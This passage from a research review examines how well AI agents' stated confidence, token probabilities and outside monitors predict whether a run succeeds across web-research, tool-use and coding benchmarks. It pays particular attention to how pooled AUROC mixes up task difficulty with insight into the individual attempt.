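Li and colleagues had far more data, with 25,840 runs on 646 questions. The questions came from three sets: BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web; BrowseComp-zh, its Chinese counterpart; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions from many academic fields. The average run length ranged from 14 steps on HLE to 32 on BrowseComp.

The study compared the model's stated confidence with four statistics of its token probabilities, such as perplexity, which is high when a text contains many tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Halfway through the run, none of the five signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60. When 90% of the run was complete, all were still below 0.70. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for each model, averaged over the three question sets.

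| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

Kimi K2.6, the largest model and the most successful at the tasks, had the best AUROC at all three points before the end and the worst at the end. Among the other models, there was no clear relation between size and how well they predicted success early on.

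Using the same signals differently hardly improved the predictions. Taking the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the AUROC at the halfway point from 0.60 to 0.62. The researchers trained classifiers on all five signals together, and none did better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run.

Suppose an operator flags every run with a confidence below 80. At the halfway mark, 68% of the flagged runs would fail. The average failure rate across the 15 combinations of model and question set was 62%, so the flag would add little information. At the end of the run, 95% of the flagged runs would be failures, and the flag would catch 46% of all failures. By then the computation has already been used, but the operator can still reject the answer or start again.

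The late improvement came from confidence rising on correct runs and falling on incorrect ones. Li and colleagues compared each run's final confidence with its average over the first 70% of the run, and found that it was 15 points higher on correct runs and 6 points lower on incorrect runs. The Sonnet models in the repair study, by contrast, had become more confident on both kinds of run.

### How much does path switching explain?

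Li and colleagues attribute the weak early predictions to *path switching*, when an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. Next, it searched for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate, at 60%, and then combined the clues, at 55%. The combined search, where its confidence was lowest, led it to a page about Francis L. Bartels, and two steps later it had confirmed the answer with 95% confidence.

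An agent's ability to recover from a failed approach limits how well anyone could predict the outcome early on. Suppose an agent starts half its runs with an approach that has an 80% chance of finding the answer and half with one that has a 20% chance, and it knows which is which. Its AUROC for predicting whether the approach works is 0.80. Now suppose that whenever an approach fails, the agent switches to another and finds the answer half the time. Runs that start with the better approach then succeed 90% of the time, and the others 60%. The same predictions have an AUROC of only 0.70 for whether the run succeeds, because the outcome now depends less on the first approach.

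To find where the AI switched approach, the researchers searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". When they checked 200 runs by hand, nearly every detection was correct, but the search had missed about a quarter of the switches. The search found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of HLE runs. In the five steps before the last switch, the rank correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 in absolute value. Five steps after the switch, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

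Hard questions might cause both more switching and worse predictions, so Li and colleagues divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups by how often the model solved them. AUROC rose in every group between the step before the last switch and the fifth step after it, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. Differences in difficulty between the groups therefore don't explain the improvement.

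However, timing could explain this result. Steps after the last switch come later in the run than steps before it, and in many runs the fifth step after the switch will be close to the end, where confidence becomes informative anyway. A better test would compare runs at the same distance from the end, some with a recent switch and some without. If switching is the cause, confidence should become informative earlier in runs that stop switching early.

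The explanation fits HLE less well. About 63% of its runs contain no detected switch, yet mid-run predictions were weak there too. Missed switches could explain some of these runs, but probably not most if the method misses only about a quarter of switches.

Li and colleagues also ran three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. They expected less switching there, because commands change files and an agent can't abandon its earlier steps as freely as it can abandon a search. At the halfway mark, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78, clearly better than the same models' 0.58 to 0.59 on web research. Half of the TerminalBench runs contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per run. That is far fewer than the average of 8.5 on BrowseComp, which fits the explanation that switching weakens early predictions, but more than the 1.3 on HLE.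 If switching were the main reason for weak early predictions, the predictions should have been better on HLE than on TerminalBench.

The agents also overlooked evidence they already had. The researchers had a second model read the first half of each of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. This monitor had an AUROC of 0.680, against 0.560 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. Path switching can make an outcome unpredictable, but it can't explain this gap, because both models had the same record.

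The wording of the confidence question may matter as much as switching. In the main experiment, the model rated its confidence that the current step would yield valuable, relevant information, rather than its confidence that the run would succeed. An agent can be right that a search will turn up something relevant and still fail at the task. Near the end of a run, a step's usefulness and the run's success are more closely related, since a page that confirms the answer is also a good sign that the answer is correct.

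Li and colleagues tried two other wordings on one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with BrowseComp and BrowseComp-zh. In both, the model estimated whether *continuing along the current path* would lead to the correct answer. AUROC again stayed low until late in the run, so the original wording isn't the only cause. But the researchers scored these estimates against the outcome of the whole run, during which the agent could change path. An agent that expects its current path to fail, and correctly expects to find a better one, should give a low estimate here but a high P(IS). The study therefore shows that confidence in a step or path is a weak early predictor of success. It is less evidence that an agent asked about the whole run, with the possibility of changing course, would do equally badly.

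### Judging finished runs in other kinds of task

Models that judge their finished work well in web research may not do so in other tasks. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested this on four sets of tasks in which an agent uses software tools over several turns. One set came from BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions correctly. The other three came from τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company and has to follow the company's policy.

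Each of five models attempted the tasks and then read the record of its own run up to its last action. The model assigned a probability, P(True), that the run had succeeded.

| Task set | Number of tasks | AUROC of P(True), lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v4 | 200 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Telephone company | 114 | 0.61 to 0.85 |
| Shop | 114 | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Airline | 50 | 0.23 to 0.66 |

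On BFCL-v4, all five models separated their successes from their failures fairly well. On the airline tasks, three of the five had an AUROC below 0.5, so they gave failures higher scores than successes more often than not. The airline figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks and as few as ten runs with the less common outcome. A model's success rate didn't predict how well it assessed itself. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66.

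Bouchard and Chauhan also ran each task three more times and measured how far the runs agreed. On the airline tasks, this agreement predicted success with an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose own judgement scored 0.36. A model that misreads the airline's policy may misread it again when it reviews the run, and so miss its mistake. Repeating the task could still expose the mistake if the model reads the policy differently from one run to the next.

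In these tasks, the token probabilities of the last step were not especially useful for predicting success. Bouchard and Chauhan scored each action by the probability of its tokens, then scored the whole attempt by its first action, its last action, its lowest score or its average. None of these four methods worked across models and task sets. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, the average over all actions had an AUROC of 0.73, while the first action alone had 0.23. Li and colleagues' advice to rely on the last step therefore applies to stated confidence in web research, and operators would need to test it again before using it with other signals or tasks.

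The simulated customer adds some uncertainty to all these figures. If it gives the agent wrong information, the run may fail through no fault of the agent, and the agent's high confidence will count as a mistake.

### Why are final judgements good on web research and poor on patches?

Confidence stated at the end of a run had a mean AUROC of 0.85 on web research, while estimates for finished patches on SWE-bench Pro had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. The difference is large even allowing for the wide intervals. No experiment has isolated its cause, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

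Answers to web questions may be easier to check than patches. The headmaster was hard to find, but once the agent had a name, it could check the name against each clue. A patch has to pass tests that the reviewer can't see, and Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer could read the code but not run it. Within web research, this would explain why the final AUROC averaged about 0.89 on BrowseComp but 0.79 on HLE, where a web page is less likely to confirm the answer to an expert-level problem. The explanation also fits TerminalBench, where agents could run commands and see the output. Their final AUROCs were between 0.79 and 0.87, so the difficulty isn't with computing tasks as such.

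Failure may also be easier to see in web research than in coding. An agent that has used up its 80 tool calls without finding a good candidate has an obvious reason for low confidence, but a coding agent that has misunderstood the fault can still produce a complete patch that looks like any other. If many of the flagged runs in Li and colleagues' data ended without a convincing answer, that would explain why 95% of them failed. Repeating the analysis on only the runs with a definite answer would show how much of the 0.85 depends on these easy cases.

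The studies also differ in who judged the work. The web agents rated their own work and had seen every step, while the patch reviewer was a new agent that had seen only the result. But seeing the steps can't be enough to predict well, because Kaddour and colleagues' estimators could see three-quarters of the run at the last checkpoint before the end and still had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Bouchard and Chauhan's models read the whole record of their own runs and still did badly on the airline tasks.

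Favouritism towards a model's own patches doesn't appear to explain the poor results. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini each judge 25 patches by GPT and 25 by Gemini, and both preferred GPT's. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT solved more of the 100 tasks than Gemini, so both judges may have been responding to a real difference in quality. GPT was also no better at telling good patches from bad when it judged Gemini's (AUROC 0.39) than when it judged its own (0.55), though 25 patches are too few to conclude more than that.

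The mix of tasks could also matter, since SWE-bench Pro tasks may vary less in difficulty than the web questions. However, five steps after the last switch, AUROC on BrowseComp was still 0.74 to 0.82 within each of the three difficulty groups. The mix therefore can't explain the whole difference unless the questions within each group also varied widely in difficulty.

Researchers could test several of these ideas in one experiment by collecting estimates for the same patches from the agent that wrote them, a new agent with the full record, and a new agent with only the patch. Letting half of the judges in each group run the code would show whether being able to run it matters more than which agent makes the estimate.

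### When the tests are wrong

Some of the patches counted as failures in these studies were probably correct. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Barkan and colleagues had used (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training. On those tasks, a model may correctly predict success because it remembers the solution.

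OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI has withdrawn its endorsement of this benchmark as well.

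The effect on AUROC is easy to work out if the tests reject correct patches at random, regardless of the prediction. The patches labelled as failures are then a mixture of wrong patches and correct ones. A correct patch that the tests rejected has the same distribution of predictions as one they accepted, so a comparison between the two comes out at 0.5 on average. If m is the share of labelled failures that are really correct, and A is the AUROC with accurate labels, then

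measured AUROC = (1 − m) × A + m × 0.5

Label errors of this kind pull AUROC towards chance. To estimate the size of the effect on Kaddour and colleagues' results, assume that 30 of their 100 tasks are broken, that the tests for these tasks reject every patch, and that the agents solved them as often as they solved the others. The corrected figures for the estimates made after the patch was finished would be:

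| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Success rate, measured | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Success rate, corrected | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| AUROC, measured | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, corrected | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The correction hardly changes AUROC. Even if the agent had solved all 30 broken tasks, GPT's AUROC would rise only to 0.65. Faulty tests of this kind are therefore unlikely to explain why final judgements were so much worse on patches than on web research, though the measured values still have wide intervals.

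Overconfidence changes much more. The gap between GPT's mean estimate and its success rate shrinks from 38 points to 23, and Claude's shrinks from 34 to 22. If GPT had solved all 30 broken tasks, its true success rate would be 65%, and its mean estimate of 73% would be only 8 points too high. This case is extreme, but it shows that the reported overconfidence depends heavily on the quality of the tests. No plausible correction would remove Gemini's overconfidence, since its estimates before the attempt averaged 99%.

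Random rejections can't explain the fall in AUROC that Barkan and colleagues found in the Sonnet models either. Under the formula, they multiply every change in AUROC by the same factor, 1 − m, which can make an improvement too small to detect but can't turn it into a decline.

Rejections may not be random, though. If a task description is too vague, an estimator that reads only the description may detect that details the tests could depend on are missing. In the qutebrowser example, the estimator flagged such a detail, the name of a setting. A reviewer given a patch sees one reasonable choice and may stop considering the alternatives. Predictions made before the attempt would then get credit for anticipating faulty tests, which could contribute to their small advantage over predictions made afterwards.

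As a direct check, researchers could use the audits to remove the faulty tasks, then recompute the AUROCs and average gaps from the existing predictions without rerunning any agents.

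## Does a high AUROC show that a run is going wrong, or only that the task is hard?

An AUROC that pools runs of many tasks can be high even if the predictor has no information about how any particular run is going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both bug fixes in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once.

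Suppose a predictor uses nothing but each task's failure rate. It gives all ten runs of the easier task a 90% chance of success and all ten runs of the harder task a 10% chance. The agent had ten successes and ten failures in total, which makes 100 success–failure pairs:

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | Harder task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right | 81 |
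| Harder task | Easier task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong | 0 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied | 4.5 |

The credits add up to 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC within either task is 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score. The predictor would help someone decide which of the two bugs to give the agent, but it would not help someone watching a run of the harder task tell whether that run is the one in ten that will succeed.

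### Same-task and cross-task pairs

Pooled AUROC covers all the pairs in the table. Within-task AUROC covers only pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. A short formula connects them:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

w = Σ (S_u × F_u) / (Σ S_u × Σ F_u)

S_u and F_u are the numbers of successful and failed runs for one model on one task, and w is the share of all pairs in which both runs come from the same task and model. The within-task figure is an average over tasks, weighted by each task's number of pairs.

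In the Django example, w is (9 + 9) / (10 × 10), or 0.18. The within-task AUROC is 0.5, and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, which matches the count.

On a real benchmark, w is far smaller. If we copied the two Django tasks until we had 500 tasks, same-task pairs would grow in proportion to the number of tasks, but total pairs would grow with its square, so w would fall from 0.18 to about 0.0007. Ranking every same-task pair correctly, instead of leaving them all tied, would then add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC.

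Information about the current run can also improve the ranking of cross-task pairs, and a predictor that foresaw every outcome would rank them all correctly. A high pooled AUROC could therefore come from information about the run, but it isn't evidence of that, because knowledge of task difficulty could produce the same number.

With only one run of each task, S_u × F_u is always zero and so is w. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same formula for language models that solve mathematics problems and notes that one attempt per problem is the standard design. Researchers with such data can either collect repeated attempts and compute the within-task AUROC, or test whether their predictor improves on a good prediction from the task alone.

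### How well does the task alone predict the outcome?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured w in public collections of repeated runs. The table below shows three of these in full. The fourth contains ten attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks by two open models, and the table includes only one of the models, Laguna-XS.2. A task counts as mixed if the same model solved it at least once and failed it at least once.

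| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed | Same-task share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 | 40.6% | 0.068% |

In every collection, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare runs from different tasks or different models. The researchers built a "difficulty oracle" that scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task. On the SWE-agent runs, its pooled AUROC was 0.945 and its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500. Reported AUROCs for the published failure predictors they surveyed are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

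For the pooled figure, the oracle leaves out the run it is scoring, since otherwise the run's outcome would help to predict itself. Doing the same for the within-task figure would distort it. If a model solves a task in nine of ten runs, each successful run has eight successes among the other nine runs, while the failed run has nine. The failed run would get the higher score, and Bulut shows that this always happens, so the within-task AUROC would be 0. The researchers avoid this by giving every run of a task the task's overall success rate for within-task comparisons.

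LiveClawBench covers ten kinds of work and 17 models, so a predictor could also raise its AUROC by recognizing which models are weak. Predictions from the model's identity alone had a pooled AUROC of only 0.568. Predictions from the task's subject area and the difficulty level its designers assigned had an AUROC of 0.826, and adding the model's identity raised this to 0.845. Most of what could be predicted without observing a run therefore came from the task.

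The outcomes of a model's other attempts at the same LiveClawBench task predicted the result better still, although there were usually only two such attempts. They gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 for a predictor that used the current run but no earlier outcomes. Adding the full record of the current run to the outcomes of the other attempts raised the AUROC to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103.

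The same pattern appears outside software. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined 18 combinations of company, model and agent configuration on the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. A predictor that used only the outcomes of a task's other runs, typically three, had a median AUROC of 0.855. Bulut found much the same in 192,315 solutions to mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Predicting whether a solution was correct from whether the model's other solutions to the same problem were correct gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other solution.

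### Predicting difficulty without any attempts

These predictors need earlier attempts at the same task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict difficulty for tasks that no agent has tried. They start from item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

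An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty, β, has an even chance of succeeding. Researchers usually estimate β from the results of people or agents who have attempted the task. Ge and colleagues instead estimate it from the problem description, the code repository, the tests and a reference solution. They use language models to convert these into an embedding, which represents the text numerically, and a set of ratings, for example of how much specialized knowledge the task requires.

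They fitted the method on four-fifths of the tasks in a benchmark and predicted which agents would solve each of the rest, repeating this until every task had been held out. The table gives the AUROCs. GSO is a collection of tasks about making software run faster.

| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | Ratings of the problem description | All sources, ratings and embeddings | Fitted to every outcome |
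|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The last column is an upper bound because that version was fitted to the same outcomes it predicts. Still, it achieves an AUROC above 0.91 on all four benchmarks without using any information about how the agent attempted the task.

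Part of each score reflects differences between agents. An agent's average success rate can't predict which tasks it will fail, so for one agent alone that rate would have an AUROC of 0.5. Here it has an AUROC above 0.65 because strong and weak agents are pooled. Adding the task features raises the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.12. An agent forecasting its own success would not have some of those features, namely the tests and the reference solution.

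The method also transfers imperfectly to new benchmarks. When Ge and colleagues fitted it on the other three benchmarks and applied it to SWE-bench Pro, the best version scored 0.696, while predicting from a model's average success rate scored 0.571. Even so, anyone who reports a pooled AUROC of 0.8 for a failure monitor should first show the AUROC of predictions made from the task description alone.

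### What early monitors detect

With the difficulty of the task held fixed, monitors of the first few steps did little better than chance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on simple features of the run so far, such as the length of messages, the number of errors, repeated actions and the variety of tools used. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. On the SWE-agent runs, the results were:

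| Observed so far | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

After two turns, the predictor seems moderately useful judged by its pooled AUROC, but nearly useless judged by its within-task AUROC. Training a predictor to rank runs of the same task helped only a little, with a within-task AUROC of 0.547 after five turns.

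Published systems did no better at this stage. The rebuilt version of Automata had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn. EarlyEval, a system designed to predict failure early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the SWE-rebench runs before the agent had done anything, though its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.500. After the first step, 14 variants of EarlyEval had within-task AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.52.

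A within-task AUROC near 0.5 may mean that there was no warning sign to detect. Early in a run, the outcome may still depend on choices the agent hasn't made. The chance of success given the run so far, q_t, may then be nearly the same for runs that later succeed and runs that later fail, so no monitor could separate them well.

Bulut's experiments show that a model can be partway through a solution and still have close to an even chance of success. He cut off solutions by two small models at various points and had the model continue from each point several times, within a fixed token limit. At 148 of these points, between one and three of the first four continuations succeeded. After four more continuations from each, 55 of the points still had between three and five successes out of eight. He had selected these points because the outcome looked uncertain, so they don't show how common such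 states are.

### Why does the signal grow in one collection but not in another?

The SWE-agent runs became more predictable as they went on, but the SWE-rebench runs did not. From the second turn to the twentieth, the within-task AUROC for SWE-rebench stayed between 0.49 and 0.50, and the pooled AUROC around 0.67.

The loss of short runs does not explain the result, because the within-task AUROC also rose, from 0.509 to 0.598, among the SWE-agent runs that reached turn ten. Nor does the difference in features between the two collections, because the results changed by at most 0.035 when the researchers applied the SWE-rebench features to the SWE-agent runs.

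EarlyEval's within-task AUROC on the SWE-rebench runs stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run, when its pooled AUROC had reached 0.77. So predicting too early, at 20 turns, doesn't fully explain the weak within-task result.

The most likely explanation is the strength of the agent. The SWE-agent runs came from three Llama 3 models, which failed 83% of the time, and the SWE-rebench runs came from the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, which failed 52% of the time. The within-task AUROC after ten turns also differed within the SWE-agent collection, from 0.636 for the smallest Llama model to 0.569 for the largest. But the two collections also differ in their tasks and in the software that connects the model to its tools, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the model.

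LiveClawBench compared 17 models on the same tasks. Failures tended to be harder to predict for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.66 between capability and within-task AUROC. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

The figures for individual models are imprecise because the collection's 500 or so mixed combinations of model and task supply only 1,000 same-task pairs. If those pairs were spread evenly across models, each model would have about 59, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.075 for a predictor at chance. The results for the two strongest models are therefore consistent with 0.5, while 0.832 is clearly above it. This noise would tend to weaken a correlation rather than create one.

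A weak agent may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that has already produced an error. A strong agent that has misunderstood the bug can work smoothly towards the wrong patch, and these predictors' features would hardly reflect the mistake. This would explain the correlation, but the researchers didn't test it and report only an association.

Task selection could also contribute to the gap between the AUROCs of 0.832 and 0.444. The within-task comparison includes only tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these tasks are harder when the model is stronger. The two AUROCs therefore come partly from different tasks, even though every model attempted the same benchmark. Comparing models only on tasks that all of them sometimes solve and sometimes fail would remove this difference, but it would leave few tasks.

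### Reasoning problems

Bulut tested both options for separating difficulty from insight into the attempt. For the comparison with a task-only prediction, he used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple word and symbol counts, and which of two small models was attempting it. This prediction had an AUROC of 0.83 on problems held out for a single final test. Adding 15 statistics from the first 512 tokens of the attempt raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so there was no clear benefit, but a moderate one could not be ruled out.

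The within-task comparison used 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe of the model's activations at the fourth token had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. This interval rules out all but a very small average effect for this probe.

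A further analysis did find early signs of failure in three of the 22 problems, where a probe fitted to the individual problem scored between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of these, the failed solutions were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the correct ones, because the model had answered without working through the problem. Some failures can therefore be detected from the first tokens, but these three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures in the data set.

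### High same-task AUROCs in *Divergent Paths*

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports much higher same-task figures. The researchers tested three models on τ²-bench, BFCLv3 (calling software functions) and AgentClinic (simulated medical diagnosis). They discarded tasks that a model always solved or always failed in ten trial runs, then had the models attempt each remaining task 50 times.

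Gill and colleagues turned every action and every response from the environment into an embedding. They trained simple classifiers on about 33 runs of a task with known outcomes, then used them to predict the outcomes of other runs of the same task. The best classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 across the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain these scores, because only runs of the same task were compared with each other.

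These classifiers read complete runs, which partly explains why they did better than the early monitors. It can't be the whole explanation, because the behavioural features that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used reached a within-task AUROC of only 0.656 on complete runs in the Latent Programming Horizons collection.

The labelled runs of the same task probably matter a great deal. A classifier trained on 33 attempts to help one customer can learn that the successful ones changed a certain booking and the failed ones issued a refund. A monitor not trained on the task would have to determine which action was right. The kind of task may matter too, since success in customer service often depends on a single function call, while a faulty patch can differ from a correct one in a detail that an embedding doesn't capture. Training such classifiers on repeated coding runs, with and without labelled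 runs of the test task, would separate the two effects.

*Divergent Paths* also shows no simple relationship between a model's capability and how predictable its outcomes are. DeepSeek-V3.2, chosen as the strong model, had the most predictable outcomes of the three models on τ²-bench and the least predictable on BFCLv3.

Gill and colleagues also developed a network, Precog-RM, that learns from other tasks how to compare runs and then needs only a few labelled runs of a new task. One version predicts the outcome partway through a run, but only when its confidence passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, it made early predictions for 45% of τ²-bench runs, of which 84% were correct, and for 37% of BFCLv3 runs, of which 90% were correct. On AgentClinic, its accuracy was close to chance.

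Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUROC here because, if most runs of a task succeed, predicting success for every run is also accurate. The 84% and 90% therefore need to be compared with each task's base rate. Still, a network given only the beginning of a run could apparently predict some outcomes in two of the three benchmarks.

An agent predicting its own success usually has no record of earlier attempts at the same task or their outcomes. So although *Divergent Paths* is good evidence that runs contain information about their outcomes, it doesn't show that an agent could extract it from a single run.

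### Four ways to compare an agent's confidence

For an agent that states its confidence at every step, the position in the run is another source of misleading success. Hathidara defines four AUROCs that differ in which confidence values they compare:

| AUROC | What it compares | What can raise it above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Task difficulty, position in the run, insight into the attempt |
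| Between-task | The average confidence on different tasks | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed runs of the same task | Position in the run, insight into the attempt |
| Depth-matched | Steps with the same number in successful and failed runs of the same task | Insight into the attempt |

The two Django tasks show how far these figures can differ. Suppose every successful run takes 10 steps and every failed run takes 30. The agent starts at 80% confidence on the easier task and 40% on the harder one, and it loses one percentage point per step whatever happens. Its pooled AUROC is 0.96. Its within-task AUROC is 0.83, because failed runs last longer and so include more low-confidence steps. Its depth-matched AUROC is 0.50, because at any given step the agent is equally confident in every run of a task.

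Within-task AUROC is enough when each run gives one prediction at a fixed step, as in the table of SWE-agent results. When researchers pool predictions from different steps of each run, they need the depth-matched version of within-task AUROC. By that measure, the confidence of Hathidara's small model in ALFWorld contained some information about the attempt itself.

### What this means for published self-predictions

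Most of the evidence about agents' forecasts of their own success comes from studies with one outcome per task, including those by Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues. Neither of these two studies compares a success and a failure on the same task, so every AUROC they report is based on comparisons between different tasks.

AUROC can improve during a run even if a model's confidence doesn't track how its own attempt is going. In Barkan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and three other models ranked tasks better at the end of their runs than after the first tool call. Their confidence may have fallen because the attempt was going badly, or because the code they had read indicated that the task was hard. In the second case, it would have fallen just as much in an attempt that was about to succeed.

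A low AUROC is more informative than a high one in these studies. An estimator that could reliably tell a working patch from a broken one would also correctly rank most pairs of patches from different tasks. The AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches are therefore evidence that the estimators could neither reliably recognize a working patch nor judge a task's difficulty well.

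In some cases, though, pooling tasks lowers the AUROC. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in its successes and 80% in its failures on one kind of task, and 60% and 50% on another kind that is no harder. It separates successes from failures perfectly within each kind. But if both kinds have equal numbers of successes and failures, its pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because it ranks failures of the first kind above successes of the second. With many kinds of task and larger differences between them, the pooled figure would approach 0.5. An evaluator would need repeated runs of the same task to discover that such an agent knew which attempts had worked.

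The agents may not be especially good at judging difficulty either. Before the attempt, Kaddour and colleagues' estimators had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 on SWE-bench Pro. Ge and colleagues' method scored 0.718 on the same benchmark from the problem description alone, but pooling strong and weak agents raised that figure, and knowing only each agent's average success rate gave 0.656. A fair comparison would apply Ge and colleagues' method to the 100 tasks Kaddour and colleagues used, one agent at a time.

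Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about self-reports on repeated attempts in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They had five open reasoning models solve problems from one science and three mathematics benchmarks, with 64 or 128 solutions per problem. They computed an AUROC for each problem that had both correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged over problems.

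| Signal | Mean of the 20 AUROCs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Whether the answer returns on a second try | 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.80 |

Models stated their confidence after completing a solution, but it hardly distinguished a model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The last row shows the researchers' own method, in which they cut off a solution after three-quarters of its length, had the model finish it again and checked whether it reached the same answer. On a set of science olympiad problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached the same answer 66% of the time when that answer was correct and 22% when it was wrong.

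The solutions therefore contained information about their correctness that the models' stated confidence did not reflect. Each solution was a single answer, written without tools or feedback from an environment, so an agent that sees a test fail might judge its own work better. The web-research runs of Li and colleagues could help settle this, because eight attempts at each question are enough to compute a within-task AUROC for stated confidence. Their comparison within three difficulty groups is less strict, since questions in the same group can still differ greatly in difficulty.

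### When few tasks have mixed outcomes

Within-task AUROC leaves out tasks that a model always solves or always fails, because they supply no pairs of successful and failed runs to compare. In the collections of repeated runs, this excluded 59% to 78% of the combinations of model and task. Many of the failures that an operator would most like to detect may be on tasks the agent never solves, and within-task AUROC doesn't measure whether a monitor would detect those.

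The share of mixed tasks also depends on how many times the agent tries. If the chance of success is q on each of r attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

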